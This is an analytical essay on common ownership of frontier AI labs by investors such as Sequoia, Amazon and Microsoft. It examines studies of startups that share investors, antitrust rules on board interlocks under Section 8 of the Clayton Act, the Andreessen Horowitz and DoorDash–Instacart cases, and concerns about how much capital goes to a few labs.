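Sequoia may therefore have had more money at stake in Anthropic than Accel had in Facebook, though its ownership share was less than a tenth of Accel's. It also has far less power over the company. Benchmark helped to force out Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in 2017. Sequoia could do nothing similar at Anthropic, because the founders' special share decides three of the seven board seats and the trust fills the other four, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

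Anthropic has accepted shareholders with much larger conflicts. Amazon and Google both sell competing AI and together own about 28% of the company, a stake worth more than $300 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Their shares carry no vote on general matters. However, Zinner notes that some of Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over its financing and rent beyond those their shares give them, though there is no sign that they have used these rights to pressure the company.

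Sequoia's small share of Anthropic is a good answer to the worry that it might control the company or hold it back, but a weaker answer to the worry that OpenAI's secrets might reach Anthropic. If confidential information from OpenAI raised Anthropic's value by 1%, Sequoia's stake would gain between $60 million and $150 million, even if Sequoia had no votes. Whether Sequoia can be trusted with both investments depends less on how much of Anthropic it owns than on what it can learn or influence at the other labs.

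### Research on startups that share an investor

Supporters of shared investing can also point to evidence that it helps the companies. *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2023) studied 14,991 American startups between 1995 and 2018. Simply comparing startups with and without shared investors would be misleading, since the best investors may both specialize in an industry and choose better companies. Isolating the effect of shared investment required something that made it more common without otherwise affecting the startups.

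Eldar and Grennan used a change in state corporate law to study how sharing a venture investor affects startups. Directors normally may not take a business opportunity that belongs to their company and give it to another one. From 2000 onward, Delaware and several other states let companies waive this duty, which reduced the legal risk of sitting on the boards of two similar startups. Startups incorporated in those states then became 11.8 percentage points more likely to share a venture investor with another startup in their industry. Eldar and Grennan based their estimate only on the increase caused by the legal change, using a method called instrumental variables.

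Startups with a shared investor raised about 1.1 more funding rounds, in a sample where the median was two. They were 3.7 percentage points more likely to go public, compared with an average of about 6%, and 12.5 points less likely to fail. The benefits seem to have come through directors, who could pass on what they learned and direct opportunities to the company best placed to use them. Startups without a venture investor on their board gained little or nothing.

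Eldar and Grennan acknowledge that the law changes may have coincided with something else that helped startups. Their industry categories are also broad, so many of the companies that shared an investor were not rivals. An investor can help two software companies that sell different products without having to choose between them.

Taylor, Li and Liu (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied much closer competitors and found a less favorable result. After a competitor made progress on a similar drug, a startup was less likely to advance its own project and less likely to receive more venture funding if the two companies shared a venture investor. The researchers followed 1,045 early-stage drug projects at 481 startups, according to their university's publication Knowledge at Wharton.

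The venture firm NEA had invested in two companies developing obesity drugs, Intarcia and Rhythm Pharmaceuticals. When Rhythm's drug advanced to the second phase of clinical trials in December 2012, NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which gave up its obesity drug and turned to diabetes. When a shared investor leaves a company, other venture firms often do not replace the money.

Shared ownership may still be good for society. Two companies racing to develop nearly identical drugs can waste money, and drug categories with more shared ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture funding, though this is only a correlation. A more efficient industry would still do little for the founder of the lagging company. Taylor and colleagues concluded that shared ownership had both social benefits and social costs, since the investors also seemed to be protecting their surviving projects from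 competition.

*Strategic Investment in Competitors* (Leccese, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two studies. Leccese sorted technology startups funded between 2008 and 2021 into about 200 narrow lines of business and looked at the order in which investors backed them. A startup tended to do worse after its investor funded a competitor, while the competitor raised at least 48% more venture capital than startups that did not share an investor with a rival. Leccese attributes part of this gap to investors choosing better companies as they learn about a market, and part to their giving the newer company more support. When an investor backed both companies in the same year, both tended to benefit.

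Sequoia invested in OpenAI three years before it backed xAI and Safe Superintelligence, and more than four years before it backed Anthropic. If Leccese's pattern applied to the labs, OpenAI would be the lab with reason to complain.

This evidence probably applies only weakly to Sequoia. The benefits that Eldar and Grennan found depended on directors, and Sequoia has no known seat at OpenAI or Anthropic. Li, Liu and Taylor found that the harm to lagging drug companies was greater where the shared investor owned a larger stake, which gave it more control. In an earlier version of their paper, they described the effect as limited to investors with large stakes and to markets with few competitors. The frontier labs do have few competitors, and their research is expensive and similar, two traits that strengthened the effect among drug companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic have hundreds of other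 investors, so Sequoia could not stop either company's research by refusing to invest again.

The findings are more relevant to Safe Superintelligence, which is much younger and smaller. An investor's advice, introductions or refusal to invest more could matter a good deal there, but outsiders can't tell whether Sequoia has that kind of influence.

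## Objections from competition law and the concentration of capital

OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly agreed to share Sound Ventures as an investor. Their consent resolves the conflict between the two labs, but customers may still have reason to object, because labs with the same investors might compete less hard. Other startups may also object if a few labs absorb the money that might have funded them.

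### The rule against shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US antitrust law, prohibits anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at once, an overlap lawyers call a board interlock. Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025) explain in *Anticompetitive Directors* (Columbia Law Review) that Congress acted after two investigations found that banks, manufacturers and railroads shared directors.

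A director who sits on both boards owes a duty to each company, and so has a reason to discourage either one from hurting the other. The director can also pass one company's plans to the other. Courts generally treat such interlocks as illegal in themselves, so a plaintiff need not prove that prices rose or that anyone leaked a secret. A claim under Section 8 of the Clayton Act is therefore much easier to prove than the claims xAI brought over OpenAI's requests to investors.

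The rule exempts small companies and small overlaps. As of 2025, it covered companies with more than $51.4 million in capital and accumulated profits. It does not apply if competing sales are below about $5 million or 2% of total sales at either company, or below 4% at both. Safe Superintelligence would be exempt for as long as it sold nothing, so one person could sit on its board and OpenAI's without breaking Section 8. Miles and colleagues suggest extending the law to companies that have no revenue yet but could realistically become competitors.

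Enforcement has been rare and mild. In 2009 Google's chief executive resigned from Apple's board after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged his seat there. Seven directors gave up seats at five companies in 2022, according to the Justice Department's *Directors Resign from the Boards of Five Companies*. Because resignation is usually the only penalty, companies keep whatever they gained from sharing a director before anyone noticed.

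### Two partners from one firm

Courts have not settled whether Section 8 of the Clayton Act also applies when two partners from one investment firm sit on competitors' boards. The Act counts corporations as "persons", so a plaintiff can argue that the firm itself serves on both boards through its partners. In a 1970s case about a bank, a federal court called this a "novel theory" and declined to rule on it without a full examination of the facts. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

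A New York federal court was more receptive in 2003, in a case against the investment firm Oaktree. The court thought that a director who cannot openly join a competitor's board would in effect serve on both boards if he got an associate elected to it and told him how to vote. But a plaintiff would have to show that the firm controlled its directors' decisions, not just that they worked for it.

Miles and colleagues think many venture firms would meet this test. A firm can instruct and dismiss its employees, and it can tell from a company's results whether the employee on the company's board is steering it as the firm wants. The argument is less convincing for a firm's most senior partners. A firm's founder who sits on a board is not obviously under anyone's control, though a court might still find that the firm was acting through its founder.

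The federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the FTC, also take the broader view. They explained it in the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), which they filed in January 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had complained that Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft from 2017 to 2023, and that a Microsoft executive, Deannah Templeton, later joined OpenAI's board in a nonvoting role.

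The agencies took no position on those facts. They argued that a company breaks Section 8 if it places an agent on a competitor's board, unless an exemption applies, and that a board observer can sometimes count as a director. They also argued that a resignation does not automatically end a case, partly because a company may still hold sensitive information obtained through the interlock.

In the same filing, the agencies addressed xAI's boycott claim, writing that an agreement to boycott can be tacit and that a target's ability to find supplies elsewhere is no defense. This supported xAI's legal argument but did not address its lack of evidence.

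The filing came in the last days of the Biden administration, but it had Republican support. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected only to an argument based on a different statute, and Melissa Holyoak, another Republican commissioner, joined his statement. The law firm Cadwalader therefore thought the FTC was unlikely to change its position on interlocks.

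### How common interlocks are

Miles and colleagues searched PitchBook's records of 75,028 public and private companies with an office in North America. They treated two companies as competitors if PitchBook listed either as a competitor of the other.

| Type of interlock | Cases found | Companies involved | Share of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person on both boards | 1,777 | 2,309 | 3.1% |
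| Two people from one investment firm | 4,632 | 2,927 | 3.9% |

In 57% of the cases involving two people from one firm, the firm had invested in both competitors. PitchBook listed an average of only 3.5 directors per company, so the search probably missed many interlocks. Among companies with at least five listed directors, 13.4% had an interlock of either type, and the figure for information technology companies was 16.9%.

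The counts do not show how many companies were breaking the law, because PitchBook's data include advisers and observers as well as full directors, some of the companies were too small for Section 8 to apply, and outsiders cannot check how PitchBook identifies competitors. Still, the practice appears too common to dismiss as an oversight by a few firms.

There is less evidence about the harm. Other researchers have linked shared directors to higher prices and more collusion, but Miles et al. acknowledge that no one has directly studied what happens when two colleagues sit on the boards of competing companies. In the closest study, Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Renping Li and Alminas Žaldokas looked at competitors whose directors served together on the board of a third, unrelated company. Prices rose about a quarter as much as when the competitors shared a director. The effect could be larger for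 colleagues at an investment firm, who see each other far more often and have money at stake in the result, but this is a guess.

### Andreessen Horowitz

The Justice Department is investigating Andreessen Horowitz over this type of interlock, Bloomberg reported in August (Sisco and Mascarenhas 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz focus of DOJ probe over board directors*). The inquiry concerns Databricks and Fivetran, which both help businesses manage their data. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the firm, sits on the board of Databricks, and his partner Martin Casado sits on the board of Fivetran. The inquiry was nearly a year old by August, so it began under the Trump administration, with which the firm has close ties. Officials had made no final decision and could close the case without acting.

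Andreessen Horowitz could argue that Section 8 does not apply to two different people, or that the overlap is too small. Databricks and Fivetran compete in some areas and cooperate in others, according to Axios' *Fed probe of a16z cuts to core of venture capital* (2026). Databricks was worth $190 billion that month. At a company of that size, sales that compete with Fivetran's could be large and still make up less than 2% of total sales.

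Venture firms had escaped such investigations, partly because it is often unclear which startups compete with each other and partly because many startups are small enough to be exempt. Axios points out that the size exemptions matter less now that AI startups raise billions of dollars.

### DoorDash and Instacart

Sequoia has its own board interlock. Alfred Lin, one of the firm's two leaders, sits on the board of the delivery company DoorDash, while his partner Ravi Gupta is the lead independent director of its competitor Instacart. *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for $17 billion in November 2026. The Justice Department will reportedly review the merger. Talks between the companies in 2021 ended over antitrust concerns.

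Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote *Anticompetitive Directors*, told Fortune that the deal raised "all sorts of antitrust alarm bells". He warned that linked directors can encourage competitors to merge, which ends the competition between them. Sequoia's former Chinese business pressed two of its companies, Meituan and Dianping, to merge in 2015.

An investor who owns shares in both companies has different incentives in such a deal from someone who owns shares in only one. DoorDash offered 26% more than Instacart's share price before news of the talks, a premium of roughly $3.5 billion. Investors who own only DoorDash shares want that premium to be small, while those who own only Instacart shares want it to be large. An investor with 1% of each company would gain about $35 million on its Instacart shares and lose about as much on its DoorDash shares. That investor would care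 little about the price and mostly about whether the combined company would be more profitable, including from having one fewer competitor.

Sequoia's incentives depend on the size of its two stakes. It was still buying DoorDash shares a year before the deal, when Lin reported buying about $100 million worth through Sequoia's funds (*DoorDash director Lin Alfred buys $100m in shares*, 2025). No public evidence shows that Lin or Gupta proposed the merger or influenced its price.

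The case shows that Sequoia's current leadership tolerates the kind of overlap that led the firm to leave Finix. Companies can become competitors after an investor has joined both boards, as happened when DoorDash expanded from restaurant meals into groceries. When this happens, Section 8 gives a director one year to leave.

### What defenders of interlocks argue

Nili (2023) notes in *The Peculiar Case of Horizontal Directors* that directors who sit on several boards in one industry can offer expertise and connections, but can also help companies collude at their customers' expense. In earlier work, he proposed enforcing the rule only in concentrated industries. That compromise would help most startups, but it might not help an investor with seats at two frontier labs, because few companies build the most capable models.

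Miles and colleagues accept that a new industry may have too few experts to fill every board with different people. They doubt that interlocks improve innovation, and wrote that no study had found that interlocks improve product innovation. But *Interlocking directorates, competition, and innovation* (Poberejsky, 2023) found that interlocks between American public companies increased the quantity of patented innovation by 17% and its quality by 30%. The companies seemed to duplicate less of each other's work. They also competed less directly, so some of that gain may have come at their customers' expense. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful products.

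Contributors to the Antitrust Chronicle (2023) objected that enforcers risked going beyond the limits of Section 8. According to Axios, venture firms might respond to stricter enforcement by taking fewer board seats. Startup founders would then lose some experienced directors, though a firm could avoid most of the problem by giving up its seat at one of the two competitors and keeping its shares.

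### Shares without a board seat

The law treats owning shares in two labs differently from sitting on both of their boards. Section 8 covers directors and officers, and Miles and colleagues state that overlapping share ownership is not itself illegal. To win a case against a shareholder, a plaintiff would need evidence that the shareholding had harmed competition. Economists disagree about whether small, passive stakes harm competition.

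Sequoia has no known board seat at OpenAI or Anthropic, so on the public evidence its investments in the two labs do not violate Section 8. They could violate it if Sequoia's partners served as observers at both labs, or if Sequoia had chosen a director at each who acted on its instructions. Information rights alone would not make Sequoia a director, but a plaintiff might cite them as evidence if the labs appeared to coordinate their prices or research.

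Competition law treats Sequoia's investments in delivery companies as a more serious problem than its investments in AI labs, although far more money is at stake in AI.

### Too much money in too few companies

eWeek's *Sequoia Joins Mega AI Investment in Anthropic* (2026) quotes Roelof Botha, Sequoia's former leader, as saying that "throwing more money into Silicon Valley doesn't yield more great companies." It also describes him as cautious about how much was going to a few AI giants.

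These concerns are separate and can lead to opposite conclusions. If great companies are rare, an investor with billions of dollars has few good places to put the money, which is a reason to invest more in the best labs. The case against concentration holds only if promising startups are going without money because the labs have taken it.

*Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's February 2026 round brought in commitments of $110 billion. That round and Anthropic's Series G and Series H totaled $205 billion, more than twice the $90 billion that Andreessen Horowitz managed at the start of the year.

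Much of that money, however, would never have gone to small startups. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's $110 billion round, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Amazon was to pay $15 billion at first and the rest if OpenAI met certain conditions. Without OpenAI, Amazon would probably have spent the money on its own data centers or AI models. Counting the whole round as venture capital would therefore exaggerate how much the labs had taken from other startups.

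Sequoia's money is closer to the kind startups depend on. The $2.5 billion it put into Anthropic in May would have paid for about 70 rounds the size of Finix's $35 million Series B. But Sequoia's limited partners had committed that money to a separate fund for late-stage investments. The harm to startups would come indirectly, if pension funds and endowments committed more to late-stage funds and less to early-stage ones.

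### The labs' larger shareholders

Large technology companies own far more of the labs than any venture firm does. Siegler estimated their holdings in March 2026, assuming that investors in OpenAI's latest round would pay what they had promised in full. The table combines his estimates with the 28% of Anthropic that Amazon and Google held at its listing in November.

| Company | Share of OpenAI | Share of Anthropic |
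|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 23% | About 1.3% |
| Amazon | About 6% | About 28%, together with Google |
| Google | None listed | About 28%, together with Amazon |
| Nvidia | About 4% | About 2.6% |

SoftBank owned another 13% of OpenAI. The figures for Microsoft's and Nvidia's stakes in Anthropic are probably slightly too high now, because Anthropic has since issued more shares.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each own part of both labs, so the common ownership problem extends well beyond venture capital. These companies also have more ways to influence a lab than venture firms do, because they sell it chips or computing power. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell their own AI products. Lemley and Matthew Wansley have argued that large companies can use the directors and advisers they place at startups to steer the startups away from competing with them. Amazon and Google have no general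 vote at Anthropic, which limits this risk, but they still have influence as suppliers.

Sequoia's stake in Anthropic is tiny compared with these holdings. If the main worry is that investors could weaken competition between the labs, the technology companies are the greater concern. Venture firms matter more to the objection about startups, because new companies rely on them for money and advice that Amazon and Nvidia mostly do not provide.

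### Several labs or one

Defenders of the investments can reply that building frontier models costs this much. If investors spread the same money across hundreds of startups, none of them might be able to afford a competitive model. That could leave the market to whichever lab already had enough money and to technology companies, such as Google, that can pay for their own models. On this view, investing heavily in several labs keeps power from becoming even more concentrated in one.

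A person familiar with Sequoia's thinking told the Financial Times that the firm did not expect one winner to take the whole market and thought each lab would develop its own strengths, according to eWeek. Specialization would reduce the conflict between Sequoia's stakes, since the labs would take fewer customers from each other. But they would also put less pressure on each other's prices, so an outcome that suits a shared investor might be worse for customers.

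The cost of the models is a good reason to fund several labs, but it does not require the same investors to fund all of them. Customers would probably do best with several well-funded labs that had different owners. If there is too little capital for that, several labs with some shared investors would still probably serve them better than a single lab, especially if those investors held small stakes and had no board seats.
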